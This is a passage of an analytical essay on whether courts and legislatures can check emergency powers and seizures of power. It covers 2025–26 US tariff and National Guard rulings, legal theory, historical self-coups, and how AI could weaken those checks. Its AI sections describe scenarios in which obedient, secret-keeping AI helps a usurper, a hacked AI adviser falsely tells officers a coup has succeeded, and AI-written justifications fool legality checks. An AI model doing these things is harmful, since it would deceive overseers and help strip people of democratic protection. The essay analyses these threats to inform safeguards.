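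On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected by six to three the government's claim that the power to regulate imports included the power to tax them at any rate and for any length of time. The Court noted that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax. Lower courts had reached the same result in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals, so importers kept paying the taxes for about a year.

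The government had collected roughly $166 billion from some 330,000 importers. Mondaq's *Relief In Sight* reports that by early October 2026 the government had refunded about $126 billion, including interest. The National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* reports that the government has told an appeals court it will obey refund orders won by individual importers. But it is fighting an order that covers all importers. On 8 October the trade court certified a class action for importers who had not sued, many of them small businesses. The court estimated that without the class action, roughly $30 billion might stay in the Treasury.

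The administration also found other legal grounds for tariffs. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* describes how it imposed a 10% worldwide tariff under a 1974 trade statute that allows such measures for 150 days, then turned to a different section of the same law when the 150 days ran out. The trade court held the 10% tariff unlawful too, but an appeals court suspended that judgment. The government is therefore repaying a very large sum under court order, while importers still pay tariffs.

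The other ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), concerned the deployment of soldiers. On 4 October 2025 Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers and federal buildings around Chicago, and Texas guardsmen followed the next day. He relied on a statute that applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A trial judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and on 23 December six of the nine justices refused to lift the block.

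The government had read "regular forces" as civilian officers such as immigration agents. The Court thought the words probably meant the professional military. On that reading, the statute applies only when the president could lawfully use the army to enforce the law but would be unable to enforce it even with the army. Another statute usually forbids using the army to enforce the law, and the government had not identified an exception.

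Trump then announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland but promised to return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form", according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. He could still invoke the Insurrection Act, which permits the use of troops against rebellion and some kinds of obstruction, or claim an inherent power to protect federal property. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning, warned that the ruling might lead presidents to send the regular army instead of the Guard.

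The trial judge in Illinois blocked the deployment within five days, and the appeals court kept it blocked while the case went on. The importers also won in the lower courts, but those courts let the tariffs continue in the meantime. For somebody facing soldiers, whether a judge blocks a measure during the appeal may matter more than the final ruling.

In both cases the justices interpreted a statute without deciding whether there was a real emergency. In the tariff case, the government argued that no court could review the president's declaration, but the majority did not need to decide that question. Chief Justice John Roberts warned, quoting Jackson in the *Youngstown* steel case, that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. In the Illinois case, the Court expressly left open whether judges may review a president's findings.

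Just Security reports that none of the lower courts in the three Guard cases accepted that the president's decision was beyond review, though appeals judges overruled two trial judges for deferring to him too little. According to The Bulwark's *"Military" and "Foreign Policy" Are Not Magic Words*, one appellate judge would have barred review even if the president had acted in bad faith. A president who chose the right statute and recited the right findings would probably have had a much easier time in both cases.

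### Can law govern an emergency at all?

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, thought that law could not constrain emergency power. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the situation in which normal law no longer applies. He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee what an emergency will look like or what it will take to end it, so no rule can settle whether one exists and a person has to decide. On Schmitt's view, that person can also decide that the legal limits must give way, so they bind him only as long as he chooses.

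Schmitt defended something like this in court. In July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a presidential emergency decree to remove the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Prussia sued, and Schmitt was one of the national government's lawyers. In October the court let the Prussian ministers keep their titles and their right to represent Prussia in the upper house of parliament, but it left the police and the administration under the national government's control.

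The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus replies to Schmitt in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He accepts that rules cannot list every emergency, but he thinks law also includes principles, such as the duty of officials to justify what they do to people and to treat them as equals before the law. Legislatures can set up bodies that apply these principles even to secret or urgent decisions. One of his examples is a British tribunal in which lawyers with security clearance challenge secret evidence on behalf of a suspect who is not allowed to see it.

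Dyzenhaus worries most about a "grey hole", where the government faces some legal process that gives hardly any protection. He considers this worse than having no law at all, since the government can then claim that judges approved its actions. *Korematsu* looks like a good example.

Dyzenhaus is more convincing than Schmitt on whether legal standards can exist in an emergency, because the Belmarsh judges found and applied some. Schmitt's point about power is harder to answer. The British government changed its law because it chose to respect the ruling, and legal standards alone would not have forced it to.

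Oren Gross, another legal scholar, proposed in 2003 that officials facing a catastrophe should sometimes break the law openly. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, they must admit what they have done. The public can then forgive them, by re-electing them or through a law that shields them from liability, or let prosecutors and courts punish them. Gross wants to keep emergency measures out of ordinary law, where later governments could reuse them. He also expects officials to hesitate before breaking the law if they can't be sure of forgiveness.

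One problem with the model is that frightened people may forgive almost anything, and officials will learn to count on that. The model also assumes that the public can still punish the lawbreaker afterward. A usurper who controls the army and the next election can admit to breaking the law without being punished.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the most sceptical claim about courts in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that law barely binds a modern president, because judges come to a crisis late, know less than the executive and fear that it will ignore them, and because legislatures hand over power in vague statutes. They think a president is still constrained by his need for votes, public support and a reputation for honesty.

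*Milligan* and *Korematsu* fit this account well. The tariff refunds fit it badly, because concern for reputation doesn't usually lead a president to give back $126 billion. A trade deficit is a minor crisis, but Truman also complied during a serious one, giving up the steel mills in the middle of the Korean War when the Court ruled against him in *Youngstown*.

### Evidence from the pandemic and from sixty democracies

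Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested the sceptical view in *The Bound Executive* (2021). They surveyed about a hundred countries' responses to Covid-19 in 2020 and recorded what courts, legislatures and regional governments did about the executive's measures. Checks from these bodies were common, contrary to what Posner and Vermeule's account would predict.

Courts restrained the government in some individual cases but not in others. Malawi's High Court suspended a national lockdown the day before it was due to start. Israel's Supreme Court told the government to stop using its security service to track infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it, and the government then sought that law. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele publicly refused to obey the constitutional court's orders against detaining people for breaking quarantine.

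A survey like this can more easily count rulings and votes than measure their effects. A pandemic is also a favourable test for courts. Infection figures were mostly public, governments had no enemy to keep secrets from, and the restrictions affected nearly everyone, including people who could afford lawyers.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and estimated that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency than without one. The increase is relative, so if the yearly risk were 4% in normal times, it would be 7% in an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

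The estimate doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the decline, because a war or an economic collapse may lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy in other ways. Statistical controls can only partly separate the effects of the crisis from those of the emergency powers. The estimate is also compatible with Ginsburg and Versteeg, since courts may restrain most governments in most emergencies while a minority of leaders use emergencies to entrench themselves.

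### Permanent emergencies and AI

Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove the main limit on emergency powers. He says courts usually defer to a president who invokes an emergency, so Americans have been protected mainly by emergencies being rare and temporary. AI would let foreign enemies attack power grids and banks so cheaply and so often that the threat never recedes. He imagines an attack that ends within 48 hours but leaves behind AI systems that nobody switches off, which keep monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The president's own AI might also assess the threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

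Rozenshtein's history is open to question, because emergencies in the legal sense stopped being rare long before AI. More than 40 are in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Most are fairly narrow and have little effect on daily life in the United States. AI would make a bigger difference if it made broad, intrusive emergencies permanent. That depends on attackers keeping a lasting advantage over defenders, which Rozenshtein asserts without much evidence.

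His claim about deference has also held up only in part. In his October 2025 lecture, he used the tariffs as an example of emergency power. Within four months, the president had lost both the Guard case and the tariff case. One explanation, from a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is that businesses in the United States, unlike a foreign terrorism suspect, can afford serious lawsuits and use the full range of constitutional arguments.

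This is less reassuring when the emergency measure is secret surveillance. An importer knows that it has paid a tariff, but people under automated monitoring may never find out about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

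Letting an AI system certify emergencies could make them nearly permanent even if nobody abused it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a real emergency begins on one day in a thousand. A system checks every day, catches 99% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. The chance of an alarm on any given day is

0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011

which comes to about four alarms a year, of which only one in eleven is real. If each alarm unlocks emergency powers for 90 days, the share of time the country spends under them is

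1 − (1 − 0.011)^90 ≈ 0.63

or nearly two-thirds. If a reviewer rejected nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the real ones, that share would fall to about 16%. The figures are made up, and a real system's errors would probably come in clusters, but they show how much depends on someone checking the alarms.

A court could do some of this checking, though the government would be supplying the evidence, as it did in *Korematsu*. Judges defer to a president's findings partly because he has experts and intelligence that they lack. That reason is weaker if he has merely adopted the output of a system that he controls and that his officials can't explain. But the US Supreme Court has not settled whether judges may examine such findings, even when a person makes them.

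The approach the Lords took in the Belmarsh case is more useful to judges. An AI system's certificate might show that a threat exists, but not that a particular response is necessary or that a statute permits it. A court could therefore accept the certificate and still strike down the measure.

People can apply a time limit without understanding the AI system. Rozenshtein suggests ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them, though he doubts that Congress could get such a law past a veto. The law would also have to require the legislature's approval for each renewal and treat a run of similar emergencies as one. Otherwise the president could restart the time limit by declaring a new emergency whenever his system issued a new alarm.

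## What changes when AI replaces the people who carry out orders

When a court strikes down an emergency decree, the decree stops affecting people because officials stop applying it. If AI systems apply it instead, and they obey only the president, the ruling may change nothing. A sceptic about courts could turn this worry into a general argument:

1. A ruling by a court or legislature works only through people who act on it.
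2. A usurper needs those people less as AI takes over force and administration.
3. A usurper who does not need them can ignore the ruling.
4. So review after the fact fails against a usurper who has enough AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a ruler needing people less to not needing them at all. If he automates half his army, the other half may still turn on him. The argument therefore depends on how much of the army he must automate before he no longer needs the rest, which may be much less than all of it.

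The claim that court rulings work only through people is hard to deny if "people" includes more than soldiers. A judgment against a usurper may also matter to a foreign bank that holds the state's money, or to the engineers who keep his AI running. Developers could build AI systems that obey court orders without human help, but a usurper would have a strong reason to remove that feature.

### Refusal and delay

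US soldiers have a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders, and a president's order has to pass through several of them. *(Un)lawful Orders* (Ghiotto, 2024) follows a hypothetical order for the navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill the president's political rival. The order goes to the officer who commands US forces in North America, then to the head of special operations there, and then to the unit, and any of them can refuse it.

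Ghiotto, a law professor who spent twelve years as an active-duty military lawyer, doubts that they would. Military courts presume that orders are lawful. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order escapes punishment unless he knew it was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. The leading case is the court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley for the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Ghiotto found 42 later citations of that case, but none in which a court relied on it to decide whether an order was obviously illegal.

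A president can also add what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of legality" to an order by invoking the Insurrection Act and getting a supportive memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. An officer who refuses a lawful order risks up to five years in prison, even in peacetime, but obeying an unlawful one may lead to a trial for any resulting killing. The officer can ask a military lawyer for advice, but the lawyer also has a career to protect. Ghiotto concludes that the military could become "the vanguard of a presidential coup".

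If he is right, replacing soldiers with machines removes a check that was already weak. At My Lai, one of Calley's men refused to shoot and another refused to hand over his weapon, but neither stopped the massacre.

Ghiotto's account also suggests why a court ruling could strengthen this check. Once the Supreme Court has ruled an order unlawful, an officer who was unsure no longer has to work out whether it is lawful, and he can't plead ignorance later at his own trial. Human refusal does sometimes matter. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says that South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

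An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prison. The Institute for Law & AI expects developers to optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires something else. According to Forethought, existing military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for making sure those instructions are legal. Such a system would keep following its orders after a court ruled them illegal, because their legality never affected what it did.

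Officials can also obstruct an order without refusing it. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, describes civil servants who stall, misinterpret guidance or never learn what the president wants. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction of what would follow when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave orders from the Oval Office: "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this if a president trained a model on his own speeches and decisions and had it check every government memo for agreement with his views.

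This kind of friction obstructs lawful policies as well as unlawful ones, which is a loss for voters. But it also gives judges time to act. If an agency takes three weeks to carry out an illegal order, opponents of the order can use that time to find a lawyer.

### Leaks, speed and attribution

Courts can't rule on acts that nobody knows about. In February 2013, the surveillance challenge in *Clapper* failed for lack of proof. Four months later, Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked documents about a different programme, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The leak let opponents prove that this programme covered them, and in 2015 an appeals court held it unlawful.

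The Institute for Law & AI says that My Lai, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance Snowden revealed came to light only because an employee or officer spoke up. The Institute expects engineers to build government AI to keep secrets, and expects officials to give that AI their most controversial tasks because it won't reveal them.

AI can have this effect without replacing everybody. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system that analyses military video and images, can do work that used to take 2,000. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person involved in an illegal operation has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

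1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86 with 2,000 people

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02 with 20 people

Each of the 20 would know more about the operation than most of the 2,000 did, which might make a leak more likely. But a leader would find it much easier to choose 20 people he trusts than 2,000.

On the other hand, Forethought thinks AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and other AI systems can search it for suspicious behaviour. An automated government might therefore be easier to investigate than a human one if a court or legislature can get these records, but a usurper would presumably delete them or refuse to hand them over.

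AI's speed mainly threatens injunctions. In 2025 a trial judge in Illinois took five days to block the deployment of the National Guard. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects a foreign probe of the US electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. and retaliates by itself. Within three minutes it has disabled the attacker's air defences and disrupted its power supply. The president learns of this at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it later from CNN.

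A government could use similar speed at home, for instance to freeze its opponents' bank accounts overnight. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the victims would then have to rely on remedies after the event, which are hard to win against the federal government and may not repair the damage. But a usurper has to keep power after taking it. A court that is too late to stop the initial takeover can still declare the new government illegal the following week, while soldiers and officials are deciding whether to obey it.

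Judges also need somebody to hold responsible, as when a Minnesota judge ordered the acting director of ICE to appear in person. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an AI agent that hacks a rival politician without revealing that it works for the government. The victim may not know whom to sue, and a judge who suspects the government has no particular official to threaten with contempt. The judge could still summon the head of the agency, but that person might truthfully say they knew nothing about the operation.

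### The "double black box"

Even if a case reaches court, the judge may be unable to find out what the AI did or why. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025), a podcast about Ashley Deeks's book of the same name, describes this problem as one box inside another. The outer box is the usual secrecy around national security, and the inner box is an AI system whose workings are hard to understand. Patel (2025) notes in a review of the book that security agencies work mostly in classified settings. The Social Science Research Council's description of the book adds that AI makes security decisions more opaque even to the officials making them.

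Government secrecy and the opacity of AI systems make each other harder to overcome. A judge with a security clearance can read a secret memo but may learn little from a secret neural network. Outside experts might be able to test the network, but secrecy keeps them from getting access to it. Fred Korematsu eventually cleared his name because intelligence reports contradicted the army's claims. If an AI system had identified the supposed threat, such reports might not have existed.

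The double black box probably matters most before an open seizure of power, while a president still has to answer to the courts, because secrecy lets him accumulate power without losing a case. Once he is ready to ignore judgments, he has less need to hide anything from judges.

### Watching judges, legislators and protesters

AI makes it easy to watch the people who might resist. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to federal and state police, holds more than 60 billion images, according to Rozenshtein. He also describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration office, used Meta's Llama 2 model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. The office later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential.

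Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could search every government email for signs of disloyalty. Meta could not prevent this, because anyone can download Llama and run it. But he gives no evidence that anyone has done this.

A government could put similar pressure on judges and legislators without breaking any law. Forethought notes that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Rozenshtein adds that Congress set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would overlook minor offences. If AI can review twenty years of tax returns for a judge and each of her relatives in a few minutes, the government may well find something to charge one of them with. It can then prosecute the families of troublesome judges and leave other judges' families alone.

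Surveillance also affects whether anyone acts on a ruling. Protesters may stay home if they expect cameras to identify them. Officers who want to refuse an order need to know whether their colleagues would join them, which is hard to find out if software reads their messages. A usurper can also use what he learns from surveillance to keep officers whose loyalty he doubts away from the capital.

### The ten-unit example with automated units

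In the hypothetical example above, a president fails to close the legislature if at least seven of his ten army units refuse. If a court ruling raises each unit's chance of refusing to 80%, the seizure fails about 88% of the time.

Now suppose that *a* of the ten units consist of machines that always obey the usurper. Seven units must still refuse, but only the 10 − *a* human units can do so. The probability that the seizure fails is

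P(at least 7 refuse) = Σ (from k = 7 to 10 − a) C(10 − a, k) · 0.8^k · 0.2^(10 − a − k)

| Automated units | Human units that must refuse | Chance that the seizure fails | Refusal rate needed to restore 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 88% | 80% |
| 1 | 7 of 9 | 74% | 86% |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 21% | 98% |
| 4 | Not possible | 0% | None |

The fall is steep because the court started with a small margin. With ten human units, eight refuse on average, and the court needs seven. Replacing a human unit with an automated one lowers that average by 0.8 but leaves the requirement at seven, so with two automated units the average is 6.4, below the requirement. With three, every human unit has to refuse, and the chance of that is 0.8^7, or 21%. With four, the automated units alone give the usurper all the obedient units he needs.

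The human soldiers respect the court equally in every row of the table. Before the ruling, when each human unit had a 30% chance of refusing, the seizure failed about 1% of the time with no automated units and almost never with three. The ruling therefore raises the chance of failure by 87 percentage points in an all-human army, by 21 points when three units are automated, and not at all when four are.

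These figures assume that the units decide independently. If the human units all do the same thing, the seizure fails 80% of the time with zero to three automated units and never fails with four, so a government watching for a gradual loss of control would get no warning.

A usurper could gain a similar advantage through surveillance alone. Suppose he has no automated units but uses AI surveillance to pick ten human units that are each only 60% likely to refuse after the ruling. The seizure then fails 38% of the time, which is worse for the court than facing two automated units.

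The example assumes that a machine unit is equal to a human one and that soldiers who refuse orders go back to barracks. If they fight the machines instead, or know how to switch them off, four automated units may not be enough. But some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a usurper might need to automate much less than 40% of the army.

### How far armies and police had automated by 2026

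One objection to the sceptical argument is that armies still consist mostly of people. For decades, some weapons have been able to fire without a person approving each shot, according to a 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The US Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles can choose and attack targets by themselves under set conditions. But they follow fixed rules and are built to shoot down missiles and aircraft, so they can't surround a parliament or arrest a judge.

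The newer systems mostly help people choose targets. Maven, which includes Anthropic's AI model Claude, reportedly let US forces strike targets in Iran in early 2026 faster than human analysts alone could have. People still decided what to do with its suggestions, though Americans for Responsible Innovation says it is unclear whether they could assess them properly. As of 2026, the US military had automated the search for targets much further than the use of force on the ground.

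These systems can also fail in unfamiliar places. Developers had trained Maven's image recognition mainly on footage of Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until they trained it on satellite images of that country. A usurper who sent machines into his own capital might have the same trouble, unless he could test them there first.

Keeping a person formally in charge may not preserve the chance that someone will refuse an order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet after the unit's operator had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The Army then kept its launchers on standby so that firing required a deliberate human step. But an officer later ordered launchers made ready as a precaution, having forgotten or never known that the system would then fire automatically, and it attacked another friendly aircraft.

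Soldiers ordered to close a legislature would usually have more than ten seconds to think. The greater danger may be that officials approve paperwork without enough time to review it. An official who has two hours to approve an AI-generated list of 1,000 people to arrest can spend about seven seconds on each name. He could still reject the whole list, but he can't check whether there are legal grounds for each arrest.

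The legal limits on automated force are weak. In the United States, a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, but Forethought points out that the government could withdraw it at any time. Forethought also says that no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI.

Rozenshtein claims that all the capabilities he describes are possible with today's tools or will be within a few years, and the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar claim about many of the risks it describes. Their case is strongest for surveillance and secrecy, because the software already exists and the agencies already classify their work. Today's AI can also reduce the number of people who know about an operation, act very quickly on computer networks and hide who is behind an online attack. It can take over some of the office work that civil servants might otherwise stall.

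AI can't yet supply the robot armies in Forethought's scenarios, so a court facing a usurper would still have human soldiers to persuade. But the usurper might know much more about those soldiers than earlier usurpers did, while the judges might know less about him.

### Money, human allies and legal cover

A usurper with an automated army would still depend on the economy for electricity and spare parts, so workers could strike and close the ports and power stations once a court had declared his government illegal. Forethought argues that AI could eventually replace the strikers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1, although robots can't yet match people at every task.

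Forethought also compares a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil. Oil-rich governments often pay less attention to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The comparison shows how a ruler might manage without taxpayers, but it doesn't extend to soldiers, whom oil-rich rulers still need. Parts of Muammar Gaddafi's army deserted him in 2011 despite Libya's oil money.

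A usurper would therefore still need people to run the economy, which should restrain him until AI can do most ordinary work. Reaching that point would take far more automation than replacing four out of ten army units. But a strike may take weeks to hurt a government that has stocks of food and fuel, and by then the usurper may have arrested the strike's leaders.

A president who tries to seize power with AI also depends on allies, including the people who supply the AI. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give up certain safety limits in its contract with the Pentagon, and the dispute went to court. A company that can refuse service is a new kind of check on a president's use of force. This check is not very reliable, because government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data about how officials use its models, and officials can switch to a model that anyone can download.

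Forethought warns that a usurper could replace even his closest supporters with AI after the coup and might then stay in power indefinitely, in which case no later government would put him on trial. But the prospect of being replaced also gives his supporters a reason to abandon him early. A general who expects AI to replace him within a year has less to gain from the coup, and a court ruling gives him a respectable excuse to back out.

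A usurper may also want legal cover, which judges can refuse to give. Ghiotto's president gets his legal memo because several officers have to approve the order, and each will agree more readily if a lawyer already has. If machines replace those officers, the memo loses most of its purpose inside the army. It might still reassure foreign governments and the public, and it could help get the order past the machines if their developers have trained them to check whether orders are legal. Forethought suggests that military leaders might use AI to write justifications good enough to fool such systems.

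### Rival AI systems

The usurper may not be the only one with powerful AI. Forethought thinks a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities, because different groups could hold one another back. A legislature, a state governor or a rival company might then have AI systems able to resist the usurper's. But they would lack such systems if a few projects kept the strongest capabilities to themselves, as Forethought fears.

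Having several suppliers also does little good if everyone chooses the same one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers use the same AI adviser because it is the best available. Plotters hack it, and it tells all of these officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. Even if the supreme court were announcing the opposite at that moment, each officer would have good reason to think his colleagues believed the adviser.

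Rival AI systems would help enforce a ruling only if their owners decided to use them, perhaps at the risk of civil war. The ruling could help those owners agree on whom to support. Judges would then be addressing a handful of generals, governors and company heads instead of thousands of soldiers. Each could do far more to enforce the ruling than a single soldier could, but the usurper would also have far fewer people to bribe or threaten.

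## Courts and legislatures that confronted a seizure under way

Judges and legislators have sometimes acted against a seizure of power before anyone knew whether it would succeed. In six such cases, from Peru in 1992 to South Korea in 2024, the court or legislature prevailed in three and lost to the leader it opposed in the other three. No one in these cases had automated force, so each outcome depended on what soldiers and police decided to do.

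### Guatemala and Russia in 1993

On 25 May 1993, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended constitutional rights and dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. He also dismissed the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman, as the International Commission of Jurists reported in *The collapse of Constitutional order in Guatemala* (1993). The judges of the Constitutional Court still met the same day and declared his measures void.

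The army went along with Serrano at first, and his government censored the press. The judges then issued a second order to enforce the first. The second order told the ministers of defence and the interior to help publish the ruling in the official newspaper, according to *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog. On 31 May the defence minister announced to the nation that Serrano had stepped down in accordance with the court's decision. Congress reconvened and on 5 June elected Ramiro de León Carpio, the ombudsman Serrano had dismissed, to finish his term.

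Six days passed between the ruling and the minister's announcement. During that time protesters, newspapers and business leaders turned against Serrano, the Organization of American States condemned him, and the United States suspended aid. By 31 May the officers therefore had several reasons to abandon him besides the ruling, which had been available to them since the first day.

In Russia, President Boris Yeltsin and parliament had been fighting for months over who should govern. On 20 March 1993 he announced on television that he would rule by decree until a national vote. Three days later the Constitutional Court found this unconstitutional, reportedly with three judges voting against the decision (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The published decree left out the special powers Yeltsin had claimed on television. In April, 64% of voters took part in a referendum, and a majority backed him and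 his policies (Riddle, *Russia’s Lost Guardian*).

On 21 September, Yeltsin tried again by issuing Decree No. 1400, which dissolved parliament, although the constitution gave him no power to do so. An archived ruling by the Constitutional Court of the Russian Federation (1993) bears the same date. Parliament voted to remove Yeltsin and swore in his vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, in his place. Police sealed off the parliament building, but the army stayed out of the conflict for nearly two weeks.

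The Constitutional Court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, tried to negotiate a compromise and failed. On 3 October armed supporters of parliament attacked the Moscow mayor's office and the main television centre. Even then, the defence minister wanted a written order from Yeltsin before he would use tanks. The next morning tanks shelled the parliament building, and parliament's leaders surrendered that day. By the official count, almost 150 people died in the fighting. Yeltsin then suspended the court, which he called "a weapon of political struggle", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Shuts Down Russia’s Highest Court*.

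Both courts ruled against the president within a day, but Guatemala's army sided with the court and Russia's sided with Yeltsin. This was probably in part because Serrano had few supporters left, while Yeltsin had just won a national vote and had the backing of Western governments. Officers also faced different prospects if they obeyed the court. In Guatemala, they could expect Congress to choose a new president peacefully. In Moscow, they would have had to take orders from Rutskoi, whose armed followers were fighting in the streets.

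Zorkin may also have hurt the court by spending much of the year mediating between Yeltsin and parliament, which made it easier for Yeltsin to portray the judges as politicians.

### Peru in 1992 and 2022

Peru's two self-coups began in almost the same way. On the night of 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. He had already secured the military command's support. Soldiers occupied the area around Congress and the main court building and confined leading legislators to their homes.

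Fujimori also dismissed the judges of the constitutional tribunal, so they had no chance to rule against him. Members of the closed Congress met elsewhere in Lima and on 21 April swore in the vice president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president, but no army unit recognised him. Polls suggested that a large majority of Peruvians approved of the coup, since many blamed Congress and the courts for corruption and for failing to stop a guerrilla war. Under foreign pressure, Fujimori held an election for a new assembly that November, but stayed in power until 2000.

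Congress was due to vote on the afternoon of 7 December 2022 on whether to remove President Pedro Castillo. Shortly before noon that day, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and reorganising the courts. He had no agreement with the armed forces. Several of his ministers resigned at once, and the president of the constitutional tribunal said publicly that nobody owed obedience to a usurper.

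Peru's armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support any act against the constitutional order. It cited Article 134 of the constitution, which lets a president dissolve Congress only after Congress has rejected two cabinets. Congress had not done so. Within about two hours of President Pedro Castillo's speech announcing the dissolution, Congress voted 101 to 6 to remove him, with 87 votes needed. His own police escort arrested him on the way to the Mexican embassy, and the vice president, Dina Boluarte, took office the same afternoon.

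Castillo's lawyers later argued that the removal was itself unlawful, because Congress gave him no chance to defend himself and lacked the 104 votes its own rules required for an immediate decision. If so, it could count as a legislative coup by Pion-Berlin and colleagues' standard. But Castillo was poorly placed to ask Congress for more time, because he had just declared it dissolved.

The main difference between the two cases is that Fujimori had obtained the army's support before he spoke and Castillo had not. But Congress still mattered in 2022. Its vote settled who the new president was, so the police and the army knew within hours whose orders to follow.

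### South Korea, December 2024 to April 2025

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. A decree issued half an hour later banned all political activity, including meetings of the Assembly.

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law during a war or a similar emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so at least 151 had to get into the building and vote to lift martial law. President Yoon could have kept it in force, at least for a while, by keeping the number of votes below 151.

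The police blocked the gates. Some legislators gave up, but others climbed the walls with the help of citizens gathered outside, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, also climbed over. Around midnight, soldiers from several elite units entered the grounds, some of them by helicopter. They broke windows to get into the main building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors.

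At 1:01 a.m. on 4 December, the 190 members who had made it inside, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave soon afterward. At about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law, Yoon announced that he would lift it.

Yoon had apparently not intended to give way so quickly. According to a prosecutors' report on his calls to commanders that night, described in The Korea Times (2024), he told General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, to break down the doors with an axe if necessary and drag everyone out. After the vote, he allegedly told another general to keep going because he could declare martial law a second or third time. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag out legislators, but the Constitutional Court later found that he had.

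Several officers slowed the operation. One who controlled military airspace over Seoul held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his superior had ordered him to bring legislators out of the building. Cho told the units coming to reinforce him to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River. The deputy head of the intelligence service said he refused to help track down politicians for arrest.

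Kwak's part is less clear. He said a few days later that he had considered the order to remove legislators illegal and had told his men to stay out of the chamber. But a brigade commander under him recalled receiving that order from him. Officers who expect to be questioned by investigators have good reason to say they were reluctant, so some of these accounts may overstate it. Still, armed special forces were in the building for about an hour and never cleared the chamber, and unarmed staff could not have stopped them if they had been determined to do so.

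These delays probably mattered, because the Assembly needed about two and a half hours to convene and vote. A machine that followed orders to block the doors regardless of their purpose might have kept out 40 members, enough to defeat the motion.

Removing Yoon took much longer. A first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. A second passed on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of his party in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment*. Impeachment needs two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes, so the motion would have failed if five of those 12 had opposed it. The vote suspended Yoon from office until the Constitutional Court decided the case.

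Meanwhile a criminal court issued a warrant for the suspended president's arrest, and investigators tried to detain him on 3 January 2025. His bodyguards formed a human wall, and the investigators gave up after more than five hours. With a few hundred loyal men, he held off the court order for twelve days, until the investigators returned on 15 January with several thousand police and most of the guards stood aside.

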